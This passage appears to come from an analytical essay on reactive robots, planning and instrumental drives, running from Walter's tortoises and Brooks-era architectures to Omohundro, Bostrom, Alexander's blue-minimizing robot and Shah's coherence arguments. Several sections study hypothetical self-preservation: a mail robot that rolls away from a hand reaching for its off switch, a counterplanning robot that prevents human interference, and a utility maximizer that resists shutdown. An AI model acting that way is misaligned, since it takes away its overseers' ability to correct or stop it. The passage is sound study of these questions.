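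He backed this up with Blockhead, a program he wrote in one day to solve a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies a stack of lettered blocks in a scene of 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Its central circuit has 152 gates and controls a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene and move them. Blockhead places a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, moves it up one block, and jumps it to the right until there is nothing left to jump to. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter and moves another marker to the top of that block's pile. If anything is on top of the block, Blockhead moves the top block of the pile to the table and checks again. Once the block is clear, Blockhead puts it in place and moves the first marker up to the next letter.

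The program never records which blocks were in the way, so it treats almost all of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements alike. This is a good answer to the claim that the fruitcake problem needs a huge table. However, the count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which held the markers and in practice read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Chapman had also worked out the whole procedure beforehand, and in a world of blocks the robot can undo any mistake by moving a block again.

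*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) compared universal plans to a cache, a store of answers that a computer keeps to avoid working them out again. A larger cache takes more space but saves time. Schoppers rejected both extremes of this trade-off and argued for using more space than Ginsberg would. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) found that for N blocks his actual plans grew only as N³, while the number of situations grew roughly as Nᴺ. For ten blocks, N³ is 1,000 and Nᴺ is 10 billion. He attributed the saving to variables, which let a single rule, such as "if any block is on top of the one you need, move it", cover every block.

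Ginsberg had never denied that a designer could prepare for every reasonably likely contingency. He thought the robot must either replan when something unlikely happens or remain "permanently limited by design decisions" made when someone built its table of actions. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he found some common ground by distinguishing pure reactive plans, which prescribe an action for every situation, from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

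A later proof, in Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström's *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), put limits on both sides. It showed that universal plans that always reach the goal when it is reachable cannot in general be both small and quick to consult, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Small and quick here mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Giving up either small size or speed makes the task easy. A designer can build an enormous decision tree that the robot reads quickly, or give the robot a compact planner that finds a complete shortest plan at every step, outputs the first action and discards the rest.

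The plans must be the shortest ones, as a small example from the paper shows. A machine reaches its goal by pressing a button, and a nearby lamp has no effect on the goal. Whether the lamp is on or off, the planner produces a plan to flip the lamp's switch and then press the button. This plan would work if carried out in full, but a machine that replans after every step will switch the lamp on and off forever.

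The compact planner assigns an action to every situation, so it satisfies Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan. But it plans at every step, so even a complete list of its responses would not show whether it reacts or plans.

### Precautions against what the robot cannot sense

Kirsh asked which activities suit a reactive system, a different question from Ginsberg's about how large such a system must be. His model of a suitable activity is the jigsaw puzzle. The player can tell whether a piece fits by looking or by trying it, and placing a piece correctly never spoils a later move, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Kirsh argues that reaction succeeds when the creature can perceive enough cues from where it stands to choose its next action, and when the actions those cues favor do no irreversible harm later.

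He lists five kinds of activity that require more. The first involves other agents, whose behavior the creature often has to predict. The second requires responding to events beyond its senses, as when it takes precautions now against a future danger. The third requires an understanding that does not depend on the creature's own viewpoint, as in following a new recipe or taking advice. The fourth is problem solving, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a package. The fifth is creative activity, which includes much of language and music.

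Making tea combines simple reactions with such activities. A controller like one of Brooks's could handle the pouring and stirring. But somebody first has to count the guests and check that there is enough water, tea and crockery, and then arrange the tray so that it stays steady on the way to the parlor. Kirsh writes that when these wider considerations matter, the creature must either be "pre-tuned to the future" or be able to remember, reason about contingencies or ask for advice.

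Most of the instrumental drives that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed are precautions of the second kind. A mail robot's sonar can't detect the harm in being switched off, which is that letters will later go undelivered. A spare battery is useful for errands that nobody has assigned yet, and an agent that guards its goals is protecting what it will do later. When the danger comes from a person, the robot also has to predict what that person will do, which is an activity of the first kind.

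Kirsh does allow that a reactive creature can anticipate the future if what it perceives now contains evidence of it, and that a finite state machine can encode the future if the future is simple enough. A low battery gauge and a hand moving toward a switch are both evidence of this sort, and a built-in or trained-in drive can respond to either. But a notice on the wall announcing a power cut on Friday would have had no effect on Allen, however disastrous the power cut. If Kirsh is right, the drives of a reactive machine will cover only the dangers that somebody or something has tuned it for.

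Kirsh reached that prediction by thinking about examples and ran no experiments. He admits that he had only intuitions about how often people draw on memory and concepts while acting. Toto, one of Brooks's robots, later did a little of what Kirsh thought required more than Brooks's methods when it chose routes to landmarks it could not see.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, was the most ambitious test of pure reaction at MIT. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes the 15 behaviors that controlled its arm. They ran on eight small processors and found and grasped cans using only what the arm could sense nearby. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes the complete robot, which had more than 40 behaviors running on 24 processors. A laser rangefinder located the cans, and a compass and proximity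 sensors helped the robot bring them home.

Gat calls Herbert's abilities impressive even by the standards of 1998. But he writes that the robot was very unreliable and that there is no record of it completing a whole can retrieval without a fault. No later robot built on subsumption had matched it. Gat was not neutral, since he had designed a rival architecture, but a single documented success would have refuted him.

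He suggests that subsumption gave its designers no good way to manage complexity, and quotes a 1991 complaint by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had worked with it. Their main objection was that the architecture is not modular enough. A higher layer interferes with the inner workings of a lower one, so designers cannot develop the two separately, and a small change at the bottom can mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had advised letting the layers communicate through the world instead of through wires. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. For example, a robot with a can in front of it may have just found the can or just put it down. They also found cases in which the lower layer should have overridden the higher one.

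This is much better evidence against one way of combining reactions than against reaction itself. Tooth, a robot completed in 1989, measured 30 centimeters by 20 and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Rocky III did something similar outdoors. Both ran dozens of trials without failing, and nothing in Gat's description of them involves planning. Their software also had layers, but a higher layer gave input or advice to the one below instead of replacing its results. Gat acknowledges that Herbert attempted a much harder task.

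Tooth and Rocky III had a different drawback. Someone had to rewrite their programs to give them a new task, whereas Shakey's operators could just give it another goal.

### Sorting programs by what they remember

Around 1991, groups led by Gat, Peter Bonasso and Herbert's builder, Jonathan Connell, arrived at similar solutions more or less independently. Each design had a fast reactive part, a slow planning part, and a third part between them that decided which reactions to run. Gat calls these the controller, the deliberator and the sequencer.

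He explains the resemblance by the kind of information each part stores. Any stored information can stop matching the world, and the danger depends on what the information is about. The controller, which runs the wheels from moment to moment, should store as little as possible, and anything it stores should expire after a fixed time so that errors can't last long. The sequencer stores memories of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. It can respond to these memories, but it doesn't search through alternatives or predict their outcomes. Predictions belong in the deliberator. Planning is slow, so the controller may switch behaviors several times before the deliberator produces a plan.

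Gat's sequencer also reflects his two objections to universal plans. A robot often cannot tell which situation it is in, especially when something unexpected has happened, and a table indexed by the current situation ignores what the robot has done so far.

Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across that Gat entered in a 1993 robot contest, had all three parts. Its controller slowed the robot when the sonars detected an obstacle at a distance, stopped it when one was close, and backed it up after a collision. The controller also turned the robot away from an obstacle on one side, but had no basis for choosing a direction when the obstacle was dead ahead. In that case, the sequencer turned the robot back and forth through growing angles until the way was clear.

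In the first event, Alfred had to leave a furnished room by one of three possible doors. The sequencer aimed the robot at each door in turn, moving on to the next if it hadn't got out within a time limit. Alfred came second with this method, which Gat notes took no planning. In the other event, the robot started at an unknown spot in a maze, with a map, and had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. Alfred found a wall and followed it, recording each turn, while the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map until only one location matched. The deliberator then planned paths by exhaustive search, which was feasible because the maze was small. Alfred was the only robot to complete the task, although it had no sensor for coffeepots, so someone had to tell it when one was near.

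Chapman had predicted in 1989 that combinations of this kind would be useless, because planning required too much computation and reactive systems did not take enough account of later consequences. Alfred is a modest counterexample, because its lower parts handled details such as wall-following and Gat needed only a planner that he himself calls trivial.

Of Gat's three kinds of program, only the kind that makes predictions could give a robot a derived drive. Alfred's deliberator predicted only paths through a maze, so in practice it gave the robot none. The boundary between planner and controller is also less firm than it looks in the three-box diagram. Gat says the controller could contain the planner if the planner were fast enough or the world slow enough. He knew of no planner fast enough for realistic surroundings, and some robots of the 2020s still have separate slow and fast parts.

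Other researchers built prediction into subsumption itself. *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1994) pairs each behavior module with one that predicts the behavior's effects. Together, the predictors generate imaginary future sensor readings, which the robot can use to compare plans before it moves.

### A planner that expects interference

The design by Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues shows how a drive might enter such a robot from above. Their paper, *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, illustrates it with a repair robot that starts its day charging in a docking bay on a space station. A supervisor gives the robot sites to inspect and repair. The planner turns this into steps such as traveling to a site, attaching to it and unloading a camera. For each step, the sequencer switches on the relevant skills and waits for a sensor to report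 success. It can also choose between methods, using a magnet to hold on if the hull contains iron and a gripper if it doesn't.

Bonasso and colleagues found that the two lower layers together covered far more tasks than either did alone. But these layers could not reason in complex ways about allocating resources, and they were inefficient at reasoning about a task's consequences. The planner handled both, since the real world was too complex for anyone to prepare a plan for every situation.

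The planner they used was first developed for adversarial problems and could account for agents outside its control, including a human working near the robot. In its "counterplanning" mode, it searched for ways such an agent might undo a condition the plan depended on, then added steps to prevent this. Locking the baby in the bathroom, as in Ginsberg's example, is much the same kind of step.

This method produces derived drives, and a robot architecture included it more than ten years before Omohundro's paper. As with Shakey, whether it would extend to preventing a person from switching the robot off depends on whether the planner's descriptions cover being switched off. If they did, the reactive skills would carry out the preventive steps like any others, and someone who examined only those skills would find no trace of the reasoning that led to the steps.

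### Agents without bodies

Brooks had argued that mobile robots should be the foundation of AI research. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) agreed that researchers could usefully study complete agents in real surroundings, but argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, so he proposed building *softbots*, or software robots, which cost less, need less specialized skill and are easier to experiment on systematically. They also avoid problems of perception and movement that he considered peripheral and believed were crowding out the core questions of AI.

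The Internet Softbot's effectors included programs for sending mail, transferring files and logging in to remote computers (Etzioni and Weld, 1994, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*). Its sensors were programs such as archie and gopher, early tools for finding files and documents on the network.

While working on an earlier softbot for the Unix operating system, Etzioni's group had to return to planning and study how an agent can plan with incomplete information and alternate between planning and acting as it learns more. Kirsh's conditions help explain why. A softbot perceives very little of its world at any moment, because the contents of a distant computer stay hidden until it requests them. Some of its actions are also irreversible, unlike a wandering robot's wrong turn. It cannot recall a message it has sent, and it may not be able to tell from its sensors beforehand that sending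 the message would be a mistake.

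## 1948 to 2010: machines that kept themselves running without planning

Brooks's robots ran their batteries flat because nothing in their wiring measured the charge. Nearly forty years before Brooks built Allen, William Grey Walter designed a much simpler machine that was supposed to go home and recharge. Walter was a physiologist who studied the brain's electrical activity at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He could not build a model with ten billion cells, so he asked how much behavior he could get from two cells with rich enough connections between them. In 1948 and 1949, he and his wife Vivian built Elmer and Elsie, two three-wheeled robots with shells that he called tortoises, in a workshop at home.

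### Two valves and two relays

In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) uses Walter's unpublished notes to explain how the tortoises work. One motor rolls the front wheel to drive the tortoise, and another steers by swiveling the wheel around a vertical axis, always in the same direction. A shrouded photocell turns with the wheel, so it receives light only from the direction in which the wheel is pulling. Two valves (vacuum tubes) amplify the photocell's signal. Each valve controls a relay, a switch opened and closed by an electromagnet, and the two relays determine how much current each motor gets.

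| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate light | on | on | full speed | stopped |
| Bright light | off | on | full speed | half speed |
| Shell touches something | alternates | alternates | alternates | alternates |

In the dark, the first valve passes enough current to keep its relay on, and the tortoise travels in loops while the photocell sweeps the room. Light reduces that current. Moderate light doesn't reduce it enough to switch off the first relay, but the second valve amplifies the change and switches on the second relay. The steering then stops and the tortoise moves faster toward the light. It is usually a little off course, so the photocell soon loses the light, the steering starts again, and the tortoise is better aimed when the photocell next detects the light.

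A lamp is four times as bright at two feet as at four. Once the light is strong enough, the change in the first valve alone switches off the first relay. The steering motor restarts at half speed, and the tortoise veers away. If it bumps into something, its shell closes a contact that feeds the second valve's output back into the first. The relays then switch back and forth about once a second, and the tortoise butts and turns until it is clear. Meanwhile, it doesn't respond to light.

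Walter used a quirk of this circuit to make the tortoise recharge itself. He put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. When the battery is fresh, the lamp is bright enough to repel the tortoise. As the battery runs down, the valves amplify less, so the same lamp no longer changes the current enough to switch off the first relay. The tortoise keeps going straight into the hutch, where the charger disables its motors until the battery is full. Then the motors restart, and the tortoise leaves because the lamp repels it again.

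The weakening battery directly changes how the tortoise responds to light. The machine has no battery gauge and no rule about charging. Walter listed foresight among the animal qualities he wanted in a model, but Holland attributes it to a separate learning device, not to the tortoises.

### Did Elsie ever recharge itself?

One newspaper reported that the tortoises fed themselves from the light in the room, and a BBC newsreel announced that Elsie ran home to its kennel when its batteries began to fail. Holland examined the film and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the final run so that the tortoise would go straight in.

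He found no record that a tortoise ever completed the whole cycle. Walter wrote that, left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", their batteries exhausted by searching for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. The lamp later set fire to the hutch. The replacement hutch also had a lamp, but nobody fitted another charger.

*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a circuit analysis on David Buckley's website, also reports no record of the low-battery effect. Neither a restored tortoise from 1951 nor working replicas have shown it. According to the analysis, the circuit probably needs only fine adjustment and the right background light. K. H. Fletcher explained the effect differently in a 1951 article, suggesting that a weak battery may not be able to run the steering motor, so the tortoise cannot turn away. He may have seen the effect and guessed at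 its cause, or he may have been explaining something he had only been told about.

Two long-exposure photographs show Elsie entering the lit hutch, its path traced by a candle on its back. The evidence that bright light repelled the tortoises is weaker. Holland points out that ordinary alternation between approaching and searching could have produced the path in the photograph meant to show this. The tortoises are therefore evidence that such a machine can approach a lamp, but not that this response changes as the battery drains. They are better evidence that the design was sound than that the built-in drive worked.

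More ordinary machines provide better evidence. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) describes a standard approach in both research and commercial robots, which is to recharge whenever energy falls below a fixed threshold. This is the mail robot's battery rule, and it is a built-in drive. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) describes a group of robots that shared one charging station without communicating. They had no threshold and recharged whenever they sensed that the station was free. They worked about eight times as long as they charged, which reduced competition for the station enough for all of them to stay charged.

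### Need multiplied by opportunity

A threshold handles one need, but a robot with a job has at least two. David McFarland, who studied animal behavior, and Emmet Spier addressed this problem in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), which treats a working robot's activity as a repeated cycle. As Wawerla explains, the robot first works, which uses energy and earns money for its owner. It then searches for fuel, which uses energy and earns nothing. Finally it refuels, possibly paying out of its earnings. If each cycle leaves it with a little less energy than the one before, it will eventually stop.

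To choose between working and refueling, the robot gives each activity a score:

score = deficit × cue

The *deficit* is how far the robot falls short of what it needs, and the *cue* is how good the current opportunity is, according to its sensors. The robot does whichever activity has the higher score.

The multiplication comes from an earlier analysis by Richard Sibly and McFarland, in which the cost of a deficit is its square, so a large shortage matters much more than a small one. If an activity reduces a deficit d at a rate c, the cost d² falls at a rate of 2dc. Choosing the activity with the largest product dc therefore reduces the total cost as fast as possible at that moment. The robot only has to calculate and compare these products, because its designer has already done the calculus.

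McFarland and Spier programmed real robots with the rule. Luc Steels had designed the robots' arena, at the university in Brussels, in collaboration with McFarland. A blue light marked the charging station. Boxes with lamps on top drew on the same limited supply of electricity as the station. The robots' work was to bump into the boxes, which reduced the boxes' consumption for a while and left more energy for the robots.

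Suppose deficits there range from 0 to 10, and cues range from 0 to 1 with each light's apparent brightness. The numbers below are invented.

| Moment | Work: deficit × cue | Energy: deficit × cue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just charged | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | work |
| Across the arena, beside a box | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | work |
| Most boxes subdued | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | recharge |
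| At the charger | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 8 × 1.0 = 8.0 | recharge |

At first the robot works, even though the charger is the brighter light, because it needs little energy. In the second row, its energy and work deficits are equal, but a box is close and the charger is far away, so it keeps working. By the third row, its need for energy outweighs the better opportunity for work. As the robot approaches the charger, the blue light gets brighter and the other lights dimmer, so it doesn't turn back halfway. If the work deficit stays at 4, the robot keeps charging until its energy deficit falls below 0.8.

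This robot interferes with its competitors for electricity because a designer made it approach lamps and counted bumping them as work. Its behavior closely resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but it would keep bumping boxes even if they used no electricity.

The rule fails when something hides the charger. The energy cue is zero, so the energy score is zero however empty the battery is, and the robot keeps working until its battery runs out. Spier's remedy was an "ambient cue", a minimum value for the energy cue based on the assumption that there is a charger somewhere. The designer has to choose this value well. In the third row of the example, an ambient cue of 0.1 would give energy a score of 0.8, and even an empty battery would raise it only to 1.0, which is still below the 2.0 for work. An ambient cue of 0.3 would make the robot search for the charger.

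### How well the rule performs

Spier and McFarland compared the rule with four others in simulation, varying how far the robot could sense and how the resources were spread out. The simulated robot had two needs and a different resource for each. One rival rule always took the nearest resource, another always went after whatever was in shortest supply, and a third calculated the cost of each option. The fourth did the same as the third, but took the nearest resource if the one it selected was out of sight. Wawerla quotes Spier and McFarland as finding that their rule did "very well in all the environments". Only the fourth rival beat it, and only when twenty resources were scattered and the robot could not sense far.

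Wawerla reads their graphs less favorably. He agrees that the second and third rivals did poorly, but says that the fourth did about as well as the cue-deficit rule, and that simply taking the nearest resource did remarkably well for such a crude method. This comparison ranks the rule against its rivals, but Wawerla does not report how close it came to a calculated optimum. The ranking therefore supports no claim stronger than the "possibly optimal" in the title of Spier and McFarland's paper.

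Wawerla and Vaughan call the rule "inherently reactive" and object that it ignores what a robot loses by switching between activities. *Hedonic quality or reward?* (2016) describes an experiment in which this loss matters. A robot needs both food and drink, but all the food is in one part of an arena and all the drink is in another, with a box blocking the view between them. The robot has to take in enough of one resource to last through the search for the other. If nearby opportunities distract it, it uses up its reserves without reaching the other resource.

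### The price of not looking ahead

Wawerla measured how much worse a simple recharging rule performs than the best possible one. He simulated a robot that had to visit a series of work sites in a given order. It could recharge at a station in a known location or use solar cells that charged it slowly wherever it parked. Because the robot could always recharge from its solar cells, the rules were compared only on how long the whole job took.

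The simplest method is a fixed threshold, which the designer sets by finding the work site farthest from the charger. If that site is l meters away and the robot drives at v meters per second with a current of I amperes, the threshold is

B = (l / v) × I

To reach a site 300 meters away at half a meter per second while drawing 2 amperes, the robot must keep 1,200 ampere-seconds, or a third of an ampere-hour, in reserve. The designer has considered the worst journey in advance, so the robot only has to read its gauge.

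With an adaptive threshold, the robot instead checks at each site whether it can reach the next site and still get from there to the charger. Wawerla's own method, which he adapted from a theory of how animals forage, looks further ahead and is a small-scale form of planning. For every leg of the route that the robot can reach on its current charge, the method calculates how much energy per second a detour to the charger would gain. The robot recharges now only if no later detour, and no use of the solar cells, would give a better rate.

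In one example with five sites, the robot using the fixed threshold went to the charger five times and took 6,955 seconds to finish the job. It took 5,742 seconds with the adaptive threshold and 4,544 with the foraging method. The best possible time, found by exhaustive search, was 4,446 seconds. Wawerla then ran 83,300 trials with twenty sites each. The foraging method's average shortfall from the optimum was about one-twentieth of the adaptive threshold's and one-eightieth of the fixed threshold's. With a thousand sites, too many for an exhaustive search, the foraging method did 14 percent better than the adaptive threshold and 55 percent better than the fixed one.

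Looking ahead therefore made the robot much faster, but it required the locations of the charger and the upcoming sites. The results also came from simulations in which the fixed threshold was deliberately cautious. A reactive robot can keep itself charged, but it makes many unnecessary trips to the charger.

### When a robot should let its battery die

All these methods assume that the robot should keep going. The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda had considered why it should in a 1962 thought experiment. His Fungus Eater is a robot that mines uranium on a distant planet and runs on fungi it gathers there. Toda came to argue that the ore has absolute utility, while the fungi have only "induced utility", or instrumental value, because they allow the robot to collect more ore.

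Wawerla and Vaughan followed this reasoning to an uncomfortable conclusion. They assume that work loses value the longer it is delayed, as it does when a robot is digging for trapped miners. Since the work is worth most now, the robot should either stop when it has just enough energy to reach the charger or not stop at all and let the battery run flat. Let R₀ be the value of the work it does on its first charge, and R₊ the extra value it would gain by working with the energy for the trip back. Let β be the fraction of its value that work keeps after a delay of one second, and T the number of seconds in a full cycle of working, traveling and charging. If the robot could go on forever, its work would be worth R₀ / (1 − β^T) in total. It should therefore let its battery die if

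R₀ + R₊ ≥ R₀ / (1 − β^T)

For example, suppose the robot can do work worth 100 on its first charge, and work worth another 5 with the energy it would need for the return trip. If work loses half its value with each cycle of delay, recharging forever is worth 200, so the robot should recharge. If work keeps only 4 percent of its value, recharging forever is worth about 104, which is less than 105, so the robot should work until it stops.

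In the simulated office, where the trip to the charger took about 85 seconds, the threshold for recharging was β = 0.9979. At that value, work loses half its value if it is delayed by about five and a half minutes. If work loses value any faster, the robot should keep working until its battery is empty instead of recharging.

Even a robot that ought to recharge should not always fill its battery. When work lost value more slowly (β = 0.9997), the model's optimal charging time was 1,219 seconds per cycle, and the best time in the simulation was 1,170 seconds. A full charge would have taken 5,040 seconds, so the best policy was to leave the charger with the battery about a quarter full.

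Wawerla and Vaughan write that a robot's owner wants as much valuable work as possible and doesn't care how long the robot lasts, which they call a key difference between robots and animals. This limits the case for self-preservation as an instrumental goal. Survival is worth only as much as the future work it makes possible, and sometimes that is less than the work lost on a trip to the charger. A robot that recharges at a fixed battery threshold can't adjust for this. It would leave the trapped miners when its battery ran low, even if its owner would rather have it keep digging until the battery died.

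The comparison gives the same result after every cycle, so the designer can do the calculation once, in advance, and store the answer as a threshold.

### Dangers without a sensor

The burning hutch shows how narrow a built-in drive can be. Walter had planned for a flat battery, but the tortoise had no heat sensor, and its photocell could not distinguish a lamp beside a charger from any other lamp. A tortoise that entered the second hutch with a low battery would have found a light but no charger.

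A designer can even build in needs unrelated to survival. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* (2024) describes a social robot named Mini that "eats" when its hunger value is high enough and it detects an electronic tag representing broccoli. Mini can also drink, sleep and play, and each activity again requires both a deficit and a perceived opportunity.

Supplying its own energy doesn't make a robot resist control either. Wawerla points out that NASA's Mars rovers generated their own solar power but moved only on command from mission control. A rule that sends a robot to recharge when its battery is low doesn't affect what it does when someone reaches for its off switch. To avoid being switched off, the robot would need another sensor wired to its motors, but no more foresight than Elsie needed to enter a lit hutch.

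## 2007 to 2026: the argument that reactive policies lack instrumental drives

The argument that reactive robots lack instrumental drives is only about whether a robot would come to avoid being switched off on its own, because of the job it has. An engineer could wire a reactive robot to back away from a hand reaching for its off switch without contradicting the argument.

1. An agent has a convergent drive, in Omohundro's and Bostrom's sense, because it predicts the outcomes of several actions and finds that staying switched on, or gaining resources, serves its goal better than the alternatives.
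2. A reactive policy does not predict and compare the outcomes of alternatives.
3. Therefore, a reactive policy has no convergent drives of this kind, which means that it has no derived drives.

Suppose the mail robot has ten letters to deliver and somebody is about to switch it off. A planning robot gives each possible action a a value

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

where s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the predicted probability of each, and U(s) is the number of letters delivered. If it stays where it is, it expects to deliver none. If it rolls away, it predicts a 60 percent chance of delivering all ten, so rolling away is worth 6. The ranking would be the same if U counted parcels or cups of coffee. A reactive robot computes neither P nor U, so the letters it would fail to deliver have no way to influence what it does.

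The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. It is reassuring about a particular machine only if that machine is reactive and if a machine without derived drives won't behave as if it had them. The second condition can fail, because a reactive robot could be trained to roll away from hands without having a derived drive to do so.

Applying the argument to Brooks's robots is an inference. His papers on Allen and its successors appeared at least sixteen years before Omohundro described the drives. When Brooks denied that most of his robots stored goals, he was making a claim about engineering and about what observers read into behavior, which is not grounds for crediting him with a view about AI risk. Other writers supplied the parts of the argument, mostly using imaginary machines as examples.

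### The robot that shot at blue

The best-known of these machines appears in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). It has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a certain distance, sweeps the camera around and measures the color of the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires at the blue area and then continues. The program contains nothing else, but an onlooker would probably conclude that the robot's goal was to eliminate blue objects, perhaps because it was a surgical robot destroying cancer cells marked with blue dye.

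Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector that produces a hologram of a blue object. The camera passes over the projector, which isn't blue, and the robot fires at the hologram, but the beam goes straight through. The robot does the same thing every time it enters the room, whereas a machine that compared outcomes would have destroyed the projector.

Next, somebody fits a color-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow objects look blue. The robot does not shoot this person to prevent the change. It would shoot them if they were wearing blue, and to an onlooker it would then look as if it were defending its goal. Once the lens is on, the robot shoots yellow objects and does not try to correct its aim. This example bears on Bostrom's claim that agents have reason to keep their final goals unchanged. A planner that wanted less blue in the world could predict that the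 lens would make it shoot the wrong objects, and would therefore have a reason to stop anyone from fitting it.

Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. Even if the module learns exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot will still fire at the hologram. After the lens goes on, the module will know that the robot is shooting yellow objects, and it may be horrified and wonder why it can no longer bring itself to destroy blue ones. The module's knowledge and horror don't change the robot's behavior, because the rule that fires the laser takes input only from the camera. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and the goal belonged to the people who commissioned it.

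The story convincingly shows that knowledge produces no drives unless the rule that selects actions uses it. It is a weaker guide to real machines, because Alexander stipulates that the module has no connection to the laser. An engineer could let the module block a shot, much as Allen's upper layers could suppress commands from the lower ones, and the robot would then choose some of its actions by forecasting. Anyone who built a human-level module would have a strong incentive to connect it.

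In the discussion under the essay, one reader stated the central premise more exactly, saying that the robot does not choose its actions based on how they would affect the future. Wei Dai replied by describing a planner that would behave the same way. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change color, and assigns negative value to blue cells. This robot also fires at the hologram, because it wrongly predicts that the shot will change the hologram's color. Readers disagreed about what else it would do. One thought it would look for a mirror and shoot out its own camera so that it would never see blue again. Another thought it would do whatever reduced the number of blue cells in its model. The second answer fits Wei Dai's description better, because the grid contains only colored cells and does not represent the camera. Like Shakey,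 this robot plans but cannot derive a reason to protect itself, because its model does not include the robot.

Alexander later applied the same distinction to people. Someone on a diet may feel an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. If the cookie were gone, he would feel no urge to press a button that teleported one into his stomach, and he would happily press a button that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but he would avoid a button that removed the wish, because without it he would never become an astronaut. On this account, people protect the goals they plan with but not their urges. Since a person has both, an agent may protect some of the things that move it to act and not others.

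### Taste buds and screwdrivers

The distinction came from evolutionary psychology, where John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, adopted the distinction in 2007. Human taste buds favor sugar and fat because ancestors who liked these once-scarce foods left more descendants. Sugar and fat are now cheap, and people still eat enough of them to harm their health. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving.

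Yudkowsky compared this to a screwdriver. A designer pictured a Phillips screw and shaped the tool to fit it, but the tool contains none of the designer's reasoning, so it doesn't reshape itself when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, with the universal plans of the 1980s, a planner did the reasoning and the robot received only the finished table.

One critic replied that this confuses how something works with why it works that way. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also just executes instructions, and executing them is how it searches for the best move. The usual answer is that Deep Blue's instructions include evaluating the positions its moves might lead to, whereas animals do not estimate how many descendants an action will bring. People who use contraception to have small families, for example, are not maximizing that number.

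This is a good answer about fitness, but a creature that doesn't pursue what it was selected for can still do a great deal of planning toward other goals. A person who uses contraception, for example, looks ahead and compares outcomes to serve goals other than reproduction. The comparison with evolution also offers limited reassurance about self-preservation. Hunger, pain and fear keep animals alive without any calculation about offspring, and evolution produced them much as training can produce a trained-in drive.

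### Can a theorem show that advanced AI will have goals?

Some writers argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could not keep merely executing behaviors. They relied on results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An inconsistent agent can waste resources, like Omohundro's example of an agent that drives in circles between three cities. They reasoned that a very capable AI would avoid such waste, so it would maximize expected utility and seek power.

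Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a short proof that this conclusion doesn't follow. Take any policy π. For every history h and action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if π would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. Every policy therefore maximizes some utility function, even that of a robot whose motors twitch at random, so we can't tell whether a machine will seek power from the fact that it maximizes one. Shah also points out that Omohundro's paper starts by assuming systems that have goals and derives the drives from that assumption, which supports the argument's first premise.

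Shah sees no reason in principle why a twitching robot couldn't be intelligent. It might contain a part, like Alexander's side module, that predicts the future very accurately but whose predictions never affect what the robot does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about consistency.

The formula needs a correction if a run can end early, as a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out in the discussion. Suppose a run can last 100 steps, and π lets a person switch the robot off after step 3. Following π earns 3 points. A robot that rolls away at step 3 gets nothing for that step, but if it then follows π for the remaining 97 steps, it finishes with 2 + 97 = 99 points. A program that calculated and maximized this U would therefore resist being switched off, although π does not.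 Awarding nothing after the first departure from π fixes this, because rolling away then earns only 2 points. Shah agreed and said he had assumed that runs never end. The example shows that a machine that computes with a utility function can behave differently from one whose behavior the function is merely meant to describe.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's proof as technically sound but says it misses a connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes that connection as a pressure. An agent with weak or conflicting goals gets less of what it wants than it could, so it has reason to change itself to pursue its goals consistently. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that consistency does not logically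 require goal-directed behavior.

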